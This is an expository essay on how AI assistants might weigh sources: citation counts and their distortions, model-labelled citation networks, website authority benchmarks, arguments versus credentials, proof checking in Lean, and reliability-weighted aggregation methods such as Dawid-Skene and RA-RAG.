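Another approach is to sort the scientists by opinion and compare their records. Anderegg, Prall and colleagues did this for climate change in a 2010 paper, *Expert credibility in climate change*. They collected the names of 1,372 climate researchers, mostly from public statements and the IPCC's author lists. According to a summary by PRI, an international network of investors, they judged credibility by how many papers each person had written and how often others had cited them. Discover's *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change* reports that 97–98% of the researchers who published most actively in the field accepted the IPCC's main conclusions about human-caused warming, and that the unconvinced researchers had less climate expertise and prominence than the convinced ones.

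Critics objected that the lists left out researchers who had never taken a public position, and that editors and reviewers who accept the majority view decide which papers appear. The second objection resembles Tol's complaint about counting papers. Anderegg and colleagues replied that people rely on experts in many areas of life, such as lawyers with the relevant specialism and mechanics who certify that a plane is fit to fly. This is a good reason to prefer experts, but it doesn't show that citation counts identify them. Mechanics earn their certificates by passing an examination, not by how often other mechanics mention them.

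Citations can also count in favour of the people they criticise. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists* (2019) compares citations to 224 climate scientists and 224 "contrarians", and notes that a citation can be anything from credit to outright dismissal. Every published refutation of a contrarian paper therefore raises that paper's citation count, which makes the contrarians look better regarded than they are.

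John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how science is done, made a similar comparison for COVID-19 policy in 2022. In October 2020, the Great Barrington Declaration had called for protecting vulnerable people while everyone else lived normally. The John Snow Memorandum, published the same month, called this a dangerous fallacy and supported restrictions to control the virus. Ioannidis found that 21 of the declaration's 47 key signatories (45%) and 15 of the memorandum's 34 (44%) were among the most cited scientists in their fields, by career or by recent impact. The memorandum's signatories had far more followers on Twitter, and he suggested that this had made their view seem dominant.

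Critics noted that Ioannidis was himself a prominent sceptic of lockdowns, and that his measure of Twitter fame relative to citations, the "Kardashian index", had started as a joke. More seriously, two short lists of signatories can't show how common either opinion was among the thousands of experts who signed nothing. The signatories also came from 30 fields, and being highly cited in one of them may be weak evidence of understanding epidemics. Even if we ignore these problems, the two sides tied, so standing wouldn't have helped an assistant judge pandemic policy. Standing did separate the two sides on climate change, but an assistant needed it less there because surveys and paper counts had already given the same answer.

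### How a claim gains citations without gaining evidence

The main objection to ranking by citations comes from a 2009 study by the neurologist Steven Greenberg. He traced the claim that beta-amyloid, a protein best known from Alzheimer's disease, builds up in the muscles of people with a wasting disease called inclusion body myositis and damages them. His network contained 242 papers and 675 citations that dealt with the claim, and it looked like strong support. Greenberg found that much of this authority was unfounded, for three reasons:

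1. Citation bias. Authors tended not to cite the studies whose results weakened or contradicted the claim.
2. Amplification. Papers with no data on the question repeated the claim and cited one another, so the number of citations grew much faster than the evidence.
3. Invention. In one form of this, an author offered a hypothesis, and later authors cited the paper as if it had established a fact.

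PageRank would not solve this problem, because a much-cited review with no data of its own gets a high score and passes it on to whatever it cites.

Other researchers have since found similar patterns elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* examines the case for surgically removing bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs. Its authors, who are sceptical of the surgery, mapped the references in 51 follow-up studies and found "a frenzy of mutual citation amongst authors with shared beliefs". An article that questioned whether the surgery worked had received two citations. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* (2025) traces familiar figures about irrigation's share of the world's food and water through thousands of documents. Some citation chains ended at a document that gave the figure without a source, and others at one that didn't contain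 the claim.

The bias was milder in research on bisphenol A, a chemical used in some plastics. *Selective citation in scientific literature on the human health effects of bisphenol* found that papers reporting harm to human health were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as papers that did not. Authors with more standing were also cited more, though a few heavily cited papers had a large influence on the results. In the swimming pool literature, five of the six most cited authors worked in the same research group, so an assistant that consulted all six would have had closer to two independent opinions than six.

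Investigators choose claims they already suspect, so these studies don't show how often citations mislead. Most highly cited findings are probably sounder than most uncited ones. But errors are hard to detect from citation counts, because an unfounded claim can have as dense a citation network as a well-tested one. Some researchers also gain citations by cheating. *Detecting anomalous referencing patterns in PubMed papers* describes a way to find people who exploit their role in peer review or trade citations in "citation rings". Researchers would have more to gain from cheating if assistants sent millions of readers to the most cited sources.

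### Labelling what each citation does

One natural response is to record why one paper cites another. *CiTO, the Citation Typing Ontology* (2010) offered a vocabulary for publishing citations in a form computers can read. *Micropublications* proposed that authors cite individual claims, so readers could trace each one to the data and methods behind it. Both would make Greenberg's distortions easier to spot, but someone would have to supply the extra information for millions of papers.

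Language models can now do much of that work. For *Reading Between the Citations* (May 2026), Ding, Rodríguez Méndez and Omran built a "typed claim network" from 127 papers on teaching computers to recognise objects in 3D scans. For each pair of papers, they collected every paragraph in which one discussed the other. A model (Qwen3-Max) then wrote out the claim and labelled it as critique, adoption, benchmark (a comparison of performance) or neutral. This produced 8,260 claims, some with more than one label. About half were neutral, and only 723 were critiques.

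With such labels, a program can run PageRank on the adoptions alone, so that criticism no longer adds to a paper's score. It can also subtract a paper's critiques from its adoptions and divide by the total number of claims about it, which gives a score from −1 (contested) to +1 (well liked). For one family of methods, four of the top five papers in the adoption ranking were also among the five most criticised, which a plain citation count can't show because it counts adoptions and critiques alike.

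The benefits for answering questions are less clear. Ding and colleagues used the claims to guide an ordinary search system on 15 questions, with three runs each. Another model rated the new answers better 24 times and the ordinary ones better 14 times, with seven ties, but the difference was not statistically significant. The network did better at summarising how researchers had received a paper. Its reports on ten papers were judged more informative than the ordinary system's in 23 of the 26 comparisons that weren't ties. In a smaller test on six papers, however, a rival system, GraphRAG, drew on more varied sources every time, at about 20 times the cost.

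The labels were fairly accurate. For 85% of 150 passages, the model chose exactly the same set of labels as one of the researchers. But when it also rated each passage's tone, it rated 16 of the 74 passages that the researcher considered neutral as positive. The accuracy of the labels weakens Shwed and Bearman's objection that labelling needs experts, but using a model replaces the experts' biases with the model's. Labelling also can't make up for missing citations. If researchers ignore a critical study, as Greenberg found, the typed network will show little criticism.

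Models are also changing the citations. In *Citing Less Critically*, published in September 2026, Liu, Chen and colleagues removed citation sentences from 1,746 papers on language technology and asked six models to fill the gaps, including GPT-5.1 and other models that newer ones have since replaced. Of the human-written sentences, 19% contrasted the cited work with the writers' own or disagreed with it, compared with 10.7% to 17.2% of the sentences each model wrote. Depending on the model, between an eighth and just under a third of the replacements for critical sentences were supportive. Letting GPT-5.1 search the web made almost no difference.

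Some of this gap may come from the task, since the models had only the neighbouring sentences, which don't show whether the authors' method beat a competitor's. But the models' choice of papers points the same way. For supporting citations, they strongly favoured famous work, and the most extreme model chose papers with about 4.5 times as many citations as those people chose. For critical citations, the models picked papers that were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than people's choices. In the models' favour, where Liu and colleagues could trace the links between authors, people cited themselves or a direct collaborator 7–10% of the time, while the models chose such papers less than 2% of the time.

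This threatens the best argument for counting citations, that each one records an informed person's separate judgement. If researchers let models choose their references, famous papers will gain citations partly because they are famous, and assistants that rank by citations will then recommend them to more researchers. In *Turning Citation Networks Inside Out*, Holst and Ginis (2026) avoid citations altogether by having a model classify 617 studies of how wealth passes between generations according to their measure, type of data and research question. The resulting map shows how the field works, but not which findings are true.

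### Ranking websites by authority

Most of what an assistant finds on the web has no citation count, so the assistant needs another way to judge a source's standing. *AuthorityBench* (Yao, Zhang and Bi, 2026) reports three tests of whether language models can do this. The first compared models' ratings of 10,000 websites with the sites' PageRank scores, on a scale from 0 to 9. The second did the same for 22,000 "entities". The third, which matters most here, tested whether the ratings lead to better answers.

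The five models, all fairly small, were three versions of Qwen3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and two of Meta's Llama 3. The researchers had them rate sites one at a time, in pairs or in lists. The best agreement with PageRank, a rank correlation of 0.75, came from the largest model, Qwen3-32B, when it scored sites in pairs from their names alone. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Adding text from the sites usually made the ratings of pairs and lists worse, but it often helped a lot when two sites had similar PageRank scores. Qwen3-14B, asked only to pick the more authoritative of two such sites, improved from 52% to 84% with the text.

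For the third part, the researchers wrote 120 yes-or-no questions on medicine, science and current affairs, such as whether vitamin D can effectively prevent heart disease and cancer (it can't). They collected ten web pages for each question from Bing, choosing a mix of sites with high and low PageRank. A model answered from all ten pages or from only the pages that ranked best on some test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model used only one page.

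| Model | All ten pages | Most relevant page | Most useful page | Most authoritative page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.3 | 48.3 | 51.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.3 | 51.7 | 60.0 | 76.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.0 | 63.3 | 65.0 | 70.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 50.8 | 37.5 | 49.2 | 64.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.5 | 42.5 | 51.7 | 63.3 |

Filtering pages by authority worked best for every model. Qwen3-14B went from 70 correct answers to 92, and keeping three or five pages instead of one worked about as well. Choosing the most relevant page made four of the five models worse, which suggests a problem for search systems that select passages by how closely they match the question.

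These gains are large, but the models' accuracy was low to begin with. Random guessing gets about half of such questions right, and most of the models did only slightly better than that with all ten pages. Stronger models have less to gain because they can already answer correctly that vitamin D doesn't prevent cancer. The researchers also deliberately chose a mix of sites, which gave an authority filter plenty of weak pages to remove.

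The benchmark may also be weak evidence about expertise. Its "entities" were basketball players, films and songs, and their "authority" was the number of Wikipedia language editions with a page about them. A model's ability to identify famous basketball players doesn't show that it can recognise a good toxicologist, and models' tendency to name highly cited people as experts may also reflect fame.

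PageRank is a better label for websites, but still a poor one. The social media sites in the collection had an average score of 6.0, against 5.7 for government sites. Yao and colleagues acknowledge the problem. When Qwen3-32B rated a regional education department with a PageRank of 2 as a 9, they sided with the model, because few sites link to a local government office even if it is the definitive source on local matters. When the same model rated Baidu Tieba, a Chinese discussion forum with a PageRank of 0, as a 6, they sided with PageRank. Both decisions seem right, but the researchers based them on their own knowledge of the sites, not on the links.

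The filter that improved the answers used the model's own rating of each web address for "credibility, professionalism, official certification, or public recognition", not PageRank. The experiment is therefore good evidence that small models can usefully rate which websites to trust, but much weaker evidence for ranking by links. The filter also can't detect changes in what a site publishes, because it uses only the address. Qwen3-14B gave government sites an average of 8.97 out of 9, so it would probably have rated the CDC's page on vaccines and autism at or near the top both before and after the agency rewrote it.

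## The view that assistants should weigh the evidence and ignore the name

A reader who has a study's data and can follow its reasoning doesn't need to guess its quality from the author's job title. An assistant that worked this way would judge how strongly the results support the conclusion and give the same answer whoever wrote the study. It could have noticed that the CDC rewrote its page on vaccines and autism without any new finding.

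### How an argument screens off its author

The reasoning behind this view comes from *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality. He imagines a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent who each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener who knows nothing else gives the geologist's claim a 90% chance of being true and the teenager's 10%. Both then present full technical arguments that are equally good, with references that check out. A listener who can follow the technical details should now give the geologist a small advantage at most.

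Yudkowsky explains the change with a chain of causes. True claims tend to have good arguments behind them, and experts who know those arguments tend to believe the claims. An expert's belief is therefore evidence for a claim only because it suggests that good arguments exist. Once the listener knows how good the arguments are, the expert's belief adds nothing:

P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

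The vertical bar means "given", and the term for this effect is screening off. Yudkowsky illustrates it with a garden sprinkler that runs for part of the night. The pavement is more likely to be slippery at night, but only because the sprinkler might be on. Someone who can see the sprinkler running learns nothing more about the pavement by checking the time.

The equation holds exactly only if the listener knows everything that led the expert to the conclusion, and Yudkowsky accepts that this never quite happens. A leading expert is more likely to know about contrary evidence that nobody has mentioned, and judging a single step of an argument can require intuitions that take thirty years of practice to develop. Yudkowsky would give a claim about probability slightly more weight if it came from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than if he made it himself. But a good argument easily outweighs this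 difference. When he found a small mistake in one of Jaynes's books, the algebra was enough to show that Jaynes was wrong.

A commenter on *Argument Screens Off Authority* objected that experts rarely give a full technical case to people who can understand it, and that the arguments they do give are often a small part of what convinced them. Yudkowsky agreed, but still thought people should rely on argument where they can. He made an exception for global warming, where so many observations matter that checking them all is even more hopeless than choosing whom to trust.

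### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical proofs come closest to meeting Yudkowsky's condition, because a proof has to contain all its own steps. Lean, a programming language that appeared in 2013, lets mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. The MIT lecture notes *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describe the kernel, a small trusted program that checks proofs so that nobody has to take them on trust. The kernel accepts or rejects a proof without any information about who wrote it. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, suggests that mathematicians like Lean mainly because it lets them collaborate, even with strangers.

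In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model. The model has no degree or academic post, so readers can't judge the papers by their author's credentials. About 45% came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog. OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

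Buzzard warns that "the proof is checked in Lean" can mean less than it seems to. A reader first has to check whether the statement in the code is the theorem in the paper. His example is a line of Lean that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The line is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, so a, b and c can all be zero. Lean's kernel would reject any proof of that line, but it will accept a proof of something true that isn't the main result. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

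The code also has to run. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at 13 million lines of Lean that proved the real Fermat's Last Theorem, but his computer ran out of memory. He declined to comment on the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, which ran the code successfully.

Even then, someone has to trust the definitions. Axiom, an AI company, announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem's statement rests on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the part about the "sporadic" groups. The best evidence that the statement is right, he says, is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

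These require much less trust than an author's reputation does, and an assistant could check most of them itself. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) explains that AI has now made it possible for mathematicians to verify their own papers in Lean. Where such a check exists, an assistant has little reason to care who wrote the proof. Few other subjects have one, and no proof checker can verify, for example, that a toxicologist counted the tumours correctly.

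### What a name stands in for

In experimental science, a name can help a reader decide how far to trust work that nobody has checked. Suppose a careful laboratory and a careless one each test the same 100 claims, of which 20 are true. Both detect a true effect 80% of the time. When a claim is false, the careful laboratory still reports an effect 5% of the time, and the careless one 30% of the time.

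| | Careful laboratory | Careless laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| True effects reported | 16 | 16 |
| False effects reported | 4 | 24 |
| Share of reported effects that are true | 80% | 40% |

This is Bayes' theorem in whole numbers. With f as the laboratory's rate of false reports, the formula is:

P(true | reported) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × f)

Even if the two laboratories published identical abstracts, a reader should consider the careful laboratory's report twice as likely to be true as the careless one's. An assistant that ignored the names and treated all 60 reports alike would give each a 53% chance of being true (32 out of 60), which is too low for the careful laboratory and too high for the careless one.

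But the careless laboratory's 20 extra false reports have causes, such as mislabelled samples or discarded data. Suppose an auditor finds these mistakes in the records and removes all 20 reports without removing any true ones. Of the 20 reports left, 16 are true, so each is 80% likely to be true, the same as a report from the careful laboratory. If the auditor catches only 15 of the 20, the figure is 64% (16 out of 25), and knowing the laboratory's name still helps the reader judge a report.

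A name therefore stands in for quality that nobody has checked, and it should count for less as people check more. Someone who still marks the laboratory down after a full audit shows authority bias, which is giving an authority signal more weight than it deserves as evidence. Researchers can test a model for this bias by swapping only the authority signals on a paper.

Real error rates are much harder to find than these invented ones. Laboratories don't publish their rates of false reports, and a famous laboratory isn't necessarily careful.

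### The case against judging for yourself

In *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, the philosopher Michael Huemer (2005) argues that ordinary people usually shouldn't try to weigh specialist arguments for themselves. He compares their judgement to a measuring device. Anyone choosing between a device that is 80% accurate and one that is 60% accurate would pick the first, even if the other was their own eyes.

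If the experts agree, a layperson who studies the arguments and comes to agree with them has gained nothing over deferring, and one who comes to disagree is probably wrong. If the experts are divided, people who know far more than the layperson have failed to settle the question, so the layperson should suspend judgement. Huemer doesn't think it helps much to combine your own view with the experts', because your view deserves less weight than a single expert's and most people would be tempted to give it more. He also asks whether a professor would adopt a theory of ethics because an undergraduate had thought carefully and decided it was true. If not, it is odd to advise the undergraduate to rely on the same thinking.

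In *Epistemic Responsibility and Critical Thinking*, Vaidya replies that Huemer values critical thinking only for its reliability, but that it also helps people form a "critical identity". That may be a good reason for students to think for themselves, but someone who asks an assistant about a drug mostly wants the right answer.

The blogger Scott Alexander describes his own experience of this problem in his 2013 essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history, and found him obviously correct. Then the rebuttals seemed obviously correct, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. He stopped going back and forth after reading other cranks, who all seemed to have overwhelming evidence for theories that contradicted one another. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history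 at all, and he now accepts what professors of archaeology say.

The laboratory numbers show why this is reasonable. Suppose 20 out of 100 claims are true, and he finds the arguments for 80% of the true claims and 80% of the false ones convincing. That gives him 16 convincing true claims and 64 convincing false ones. A convincing claim is therefore 20% likely to be true, the same as before he read the argument.

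Both writers accept independent judgement in some cases. Alexander still trusts his own reasoning except on notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about, and he thinks only people who take strange arguments seriously can discover that something basic is wrong. Huemer allows that a layperson may do better than the experts if bias has kept many of those experts from seriously trying to weigh the arguments, as may be the case with homeopathy.

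### A model that has read everything except the paper

Huemer assumes a person with no exceptional mental advantages and no important evidence that most experts lack. The assumption about mental advantages no longer fits the best models, which have been trained on far more papers than any specialist has read and can solve problems that mathematicians left open for decades. This training also weakens Yudkowsky's main reason for keeping some trust in experts, because it probably exposes a model to the contrary evidence. A model can find rebuttals, replies to them and rival theories in seconds, while Alexander had to read many books to find them.

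But when a user asks about a new study, the model often has only the abstract. The abstract won't show that somebody mislabelled the samples, because the researchers didn't know or didn't report it. The model is then like the reader who can't tell the laboratory with 4 false reports from the one with 24. Having read many other papers helps only if some of them show which laboratory is careful, and the model can't use that information without paying attention to the name.

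How far an assistant should ignore names therefore depends a lot on how much of the work it can see. It can do part of the audit itself if it has the full paper, the data and the code, but very little if it has only the abstract, however well it reasons. Alexander's worry also applies more strongly to assistants in one respect, because someone who wants to mislead one can try many arguments and keep whichever works.

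### What has persuaded models in practice

Early tests suggested that models were poor at weighing evidence. Wan and colleagues used ConflictingQA, their 2024 dataset that includes the two aspartame passages, to measure how often a model sided with a passage when it also saw an opposing one. They paired each passage with at least five opposing passages, in both orders. They then edited the passages and compared the effect of each edit with that of a meaningless change, adding "Thanks for reading!" at the end. Announcing a passage's relevance made models side with it more often, but adding references or making the tone more neutral did not.

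Wan and colleagues presented this as a gap between models and people, who do care about references and tone. It isn't obvious that people are right to care about the references in this study. Another language model wrote them into the passages, so they added no evidence, and a reader persuaded by them would have been fooled. The models' tendency to favor pages that repeat the question is harder to defend. When the researchers asked the models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, to rate single passages from 1 to 5, the ratings had little to do with which passages persuaded them.

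Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, extended the test from pairs of passages to groups. The new dataset, GroupQA, has 1,635 yes-or-no questions, such as whether caffeine improves long-term memory, and 15,058 documents from Google searches, or about nine per question. The models saw no web addresses or dates. Naphade also labelled each document's evidence as strong, medium or weak, but left those labels out of the experiments as too subjective. The study shows how well models distinguish new evidence from repetition, but without the labels it can't show whether they prefer strong evidence to weak.

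In the main experiment, Naphade had each model answer questions without any documents, then gave it up to ten documents that opposed its answer. The documents were either all different or all paraphrases of a single one. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the model changed its answer.

| Model | Different documents | Paraphrases of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6 | 76.5 |
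| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7 | 75.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9 | 69.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3 | 73.7 |

All four models changed their answers more often for the paraphrases, when they should have changed them less often. In the laboratory example, a report from one careless laboratory is 40% likely to be true. If a second careless laboratory reports the same effect, and the two make their mistakes independently, the probability rises to 64%. A third such report raises it to 83%, slightly more than a single report from the careful laboratory. Two more write-ups of the first report would leave it at 40%.

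Some details make the result less alarming. With only one or two documents, different documents had more effect on Llama-3.1-70B than paraphrases did, and paraphrases had more effect only when there were more of them. An OpenAI model wrote the paraphrases, which may have been clearer than text taken from web pages. Repetition also had much less effect when the model began with one document on each side. In that case, different documents had more effect than paraphrases on Llama-3.1-70B, though this didn't hold consistently for the smaller models. Naphade suggests that search systems should remove duplicates and look for opposing views, which seems sensible whatever the cause.

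Larger models generally changed their probabilities less. After reading all the documents for a question, Llama-3.1-70B changed its probability by an average of 0.7 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for DeepSeek-R1-8B. The larger models may have given the documents too little weight, or they may have been right to change so little. The average question had about as many documents for "yes" as for "no", so there was often little reason to change, and Naphade didn't score the answers for correctness.

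The models' explanations were no better a guide to their behaviour than in the earlier study. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document's removal would change its answer most, then removed each document in turn to check. The model was right on 26% of 200 questions, compared with about 11% for guessing. Asking models to reason step by step barely changed their answers. Today's leading models are much more capable than these four and may weigh evidence better, but an assistant's statement that it relied on the strongest study is weak evidence that it did.

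### Anthropic's rule on official bodies

Part of this view appears in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its AI assistant, Claude, to think and behave. The constitution asks Claude to be "calibrated", with uncertainty that follows the evidence and sound reasoning, even if that puts it "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". Claude should also admit what it doesn't know, and express neither more nor less confidence than it has. Anthropic calls the constitution the "final authority" on its vision for Claude, but acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to it.

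Claude can follow the rule and still give weight to a source's name. EFSA's panel examined the research on aspartame, so its conclusion is evidence about that research, and a calibrated assistant would take it into account. But an official body's conclusion doesn't settle the question by itself. On the CDC's vaccine page, Claude would reach the same answer by this rule as by Anderson's procedure, because the studies and the specialists agree. The case is harder when Claude reads the studies differently from both the specialists and the agencies. The rule mentions official bodies but not the consensus of specialists, so it leaves open how far Claude should defer to that consensus.

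Calibration is also a demanding standard. If Claude disagreed with official bodies on 100 questions and was 70% confident each time, it should be right on about 70 of them. Anthropic says it may give Claude more specific guidance on matters such as how to weigh search results that differ in reliability. OpenAI's rules also cover how to present different viewpoints, which is separate from what a model should believe.

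If Claude is free to reject a government page that is wrong, a user with an argument as persuasive as Velikovsky's could also convince it to reject one that is correct. The risk is smallest where Claude can check the claim itself, for example by running a proof or reanalysing a public dataset, and greatest where it has only an abstract and a persuasive user.

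## The view that assistants should trust sources with a record of being right

An assistant that can't check a study can use the source's name as a clue to how often that source gets things wrong. On this view, it should measure that error rate directly by counting how many of the source's past claims turned out to be true. It would then give more weight to sources with better records, whatever their titles, citations or official standing. This also works for sources with no credentials, such as an anonymous forecaster or a new AI model.

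Outsiders can check much of an expert's record themselves, as with the eclipse in Goldman's example. He also points out that someone who doesn't know what is wrong with an air conditioner can still see that it works after a repair. Luck is a poor explanation for such successes when there were many possible answers, as when doctors repeatedly pick the right medicine out of tens of thousands. Novices don't have to check every expert, because experts with good records can vouch for others, including the people they train.

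The psychologist Philip Tetlock showed that credentials can be a poor guide to accuracy. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he spent about two decades collecting tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. On average they did little better than chance and worse than simple statistical rules. Having a doctorate made almost no difference, and the best-known forecasters tended to do worse than the obscure ones. Tetlock later helped to run a forecasting tournament for the US intelligence agencies. He called the top 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters", and about 70% of them kept their place the following year. Nearly all would have dropped back if they had just been lucky, though working in teams probably helped them. Politics is unusually hard to predict, and a doctorate is probably better evidence of expertise in chemistry.

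### How much weight a record deserves

Suppose several sources answer the same yes-or-no question, and that yes and no seem equally likely beforehand. A source that is right 90% of the time is nine times as likely to say yes when the answer is yes as when it is no, so its "yes" makes the odds 9 to 1. A source that is right 60% of the time makes them only 1.5 to 1. If the sources make their mistakes independently, these odds multiply. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each source's answer gets a weight that depends on p, the probability that the source is right:

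weight = log(p/(1 − p))

| How often the source is right | Weight |
|---|---|
| 30% | −0.85 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 75% | 1.10 |
| 90% | 2.20 |
| 99% | 4.60 |

The side with the larger total weight wins. The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that no other way of combining the answers is right more often. A source that is right half the time gets no weight because it is no more accurate than a coin toss. One that is right 30% of the time gets a negative weight because its answer is evidence for the opposite answer.

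Suppose that one source that is right 90% of the time says yes and several that are right 60% of the time say no. The stronger source has a weight of 2.20. Five of the weaker sources have a total weight of 2.03, which is too little to outweigh it. Six have 2.43, but even then the chance that the answer is no is only 56%. If all six copied one original, they count once, with a weight of 0.41, and there is an 86% chance that the answer is yes. Naphade's experiment with paraphrased documents suggests that language models don't reliably allow for such copying.

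### When a second opinion adds nothing

Goldman uses Bayes' theorem to show why copies shouldn't count. Suppose that X believes a claim and Y agrees. The value of Y's agreement as extra evidence depends on one ratio:

P(Y agrees | X believes the claim and it is true) / P(Y agrees | X believes the claim and it is false)

If Y blindly follows X as a guru, Y is certain to agree whether X is right or wrong, so the ratio of the two probabilities is 1 and Y's opinion adds no evidence. The ratio is also 1 if Y agrees with X 80% of the time, or 40%, whether or not the claim is true. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement counts only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. That could happen if Y did a separate experiment or checked X's reasons for flaws that X had missed.

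Coady rejects this principle, although he accepts that judging a claim by how many people believe it is often a bad idea. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his objection with the example of a weather forecaster. The people who repeat her forecasts may be bad at predicting the weather but good at judging forecasters. If so, their trust is evidence that she is reliable.

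In an invented example, a listener thinks a forecaster is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90% of the time, or to be guessing. The forecaster's prediction of rain is therefore 70% likely to be right. A neighbour who knows the forecaster's record then repeats the prediction. This neighbour follows four out of five good forecasters but only one out of five guessers, so the listener should now be 80% sure that the forecaster is good, which makes the prediction 82% likely to be right. Goldman's ratio gives the same answer, because a neighbour who favours good forecasters agrees more often with correct predictions. If the listener had already known how accurate the forecaster was, the neighbour would have added nothing. Copied opinions can therefore help an assistant that doesn't know the original source's record, but they help much less if it does.

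The philosopher Jennifer Lackey went further in 2013, arguing that there is no good way to state the principle. In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett explains Lackey's argument with a logic exam in which Chad copies Beth's answer. Chad's agreement adds something if he first checked the answer or checked that Beth was good at logic. If he copied her without checking either, his agreement adds nothing, but Lackey can attribute this to his irrationality rather than to his dependence on Beth.

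Barnett replies with an example in which nobody copies and nobody is irrational. Dawn judges the sex of a chicken by its head movements, while millions of other people judge it by its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time. When Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should consider the two equally likely. After hearing from one person who uses the strut, the onlooker can predict what all the others will say. On Barnett's account, an opinion adds nothing if you could have predicted it with certainty from the opinions you had already counted.

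This version of the principle seems the most useful for an assistant. Ten reviews that combine the same three trials in the same way may not have copied one another, but anyone who has read one can predict most of what the other nine conclude.

### Scoring sources without an answer key

The weighting rule requires each source's accuracy, and often nobody has a list of correct answers to mark the sources against. In 1979, the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way round this. One of their examples was a group of five anaesthetists who had judged how fit 45 patients were for a general anaesthetic, with no record of the right judgements. The method alternates between two steps:

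1. Guess the right answer to each question from the sources' answers, giving more weight to the sources that look more reliable.
2. Score each source by how well it agrees with those guesses, then return to step 1 with the new scores.

The sources can start with equal scores, which makes the first guess a majority vote, and the process ends when the scores stop changing. It works if sources agree mainly because they are right and their mistakes are scattered. Dawid and Skene estimated a separate rate for each kind of mistake, so an anaesthetist who was always one grade too cautious would still give useful answers.

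Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google applied this idea to the web in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015). They started from 2.8 billion facts, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA", that software had extracted from over two billion pages. The system gave each source a default accuracy of 80%. It used these accuracies to estimate the probability of each fact, reset each source's accuracy to the average probability of its facts, and repeated the process.

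The extraction software introduced far more errors than the pages contained. In an example from the paper, four pages say that Obama is American, two say that he is Kenyan and two don't mention his nationality, but five extraction programs together report each answer 12 times. The researchers therefore had the system estimate separately whether a page made a claim and whether the claim was true. An assistant that scores its sources needs a similar safeguard, or it will mark websites down for its own reading mistakes.

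The system could score 5.6 million websites. In a random sample of 2,000, the scores had almost no relation to PageRank. Dong and colleagues checked ten facts from each of 100 sites that scored above 0.9, and judged 85 of the sites trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. This is good evidence that popularity and accuracy are different things, at least for simple facts.

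The study is weaker evidence that the scores identify experts. Twelve of the 100 high-scoring sites stated too few nontrivial facts. A site about Hindi films, for instance, can score well by repeating that each film is in Hindi. The researchers also had no way to detect copying among billions of pages, so a false birth date that many sites copied could look well confirmed.

### RA-RAG

RA-RAG, short for "reliability-aware retrieval-augmented generation", uses the same approach to write answers. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, describe a procedure with five steps:

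1. A language model answers a set of test questions once for each source, using only that source's documents. Another program replaces answers that the documents don't support with "I don't know".
2. Software groups answers that mean the same thing, and the sources vote on each question. Every source starts with a weight of 1.
3. Each source gets a score, w, which is the share of its answers that match the winning ones. Answers of "I don't know" don't count.
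4. The source's weight becomes Nw − 1, where N is the number of sources. The system repeats the voting and scoring until the weights settle.
5. When a user asks a question, the system consults the sources in order of reliability until four have given an answer, then takes a weighted vote.

With nine sources, RA-RAG gives a score of 90% a weight of 7.1 and a score of 60% a weight of 4.4, so two weaker sources can outvote the stronger one. Under the log-odds rule above, it would take six. RA-RAG's weights make more sense for questions with several possible wrong answers, since the log-odds rule assumes only one. If there are nine equally likely wrong answers, two weak sources will rarely choose the same one by accident, so their agreement is stronger evidence that they are right. With n wrong answers, the equations in *Knowledge-Based Trust* imply a weight of log(np/(1 − p)). For n = 9 that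 is 4.39 for the stronger source and 2.60 for each weaker one, so again two are enough. On yes-or-no questions, RA-RAG's weights for nine sources would give the weaker ones far too much influence.

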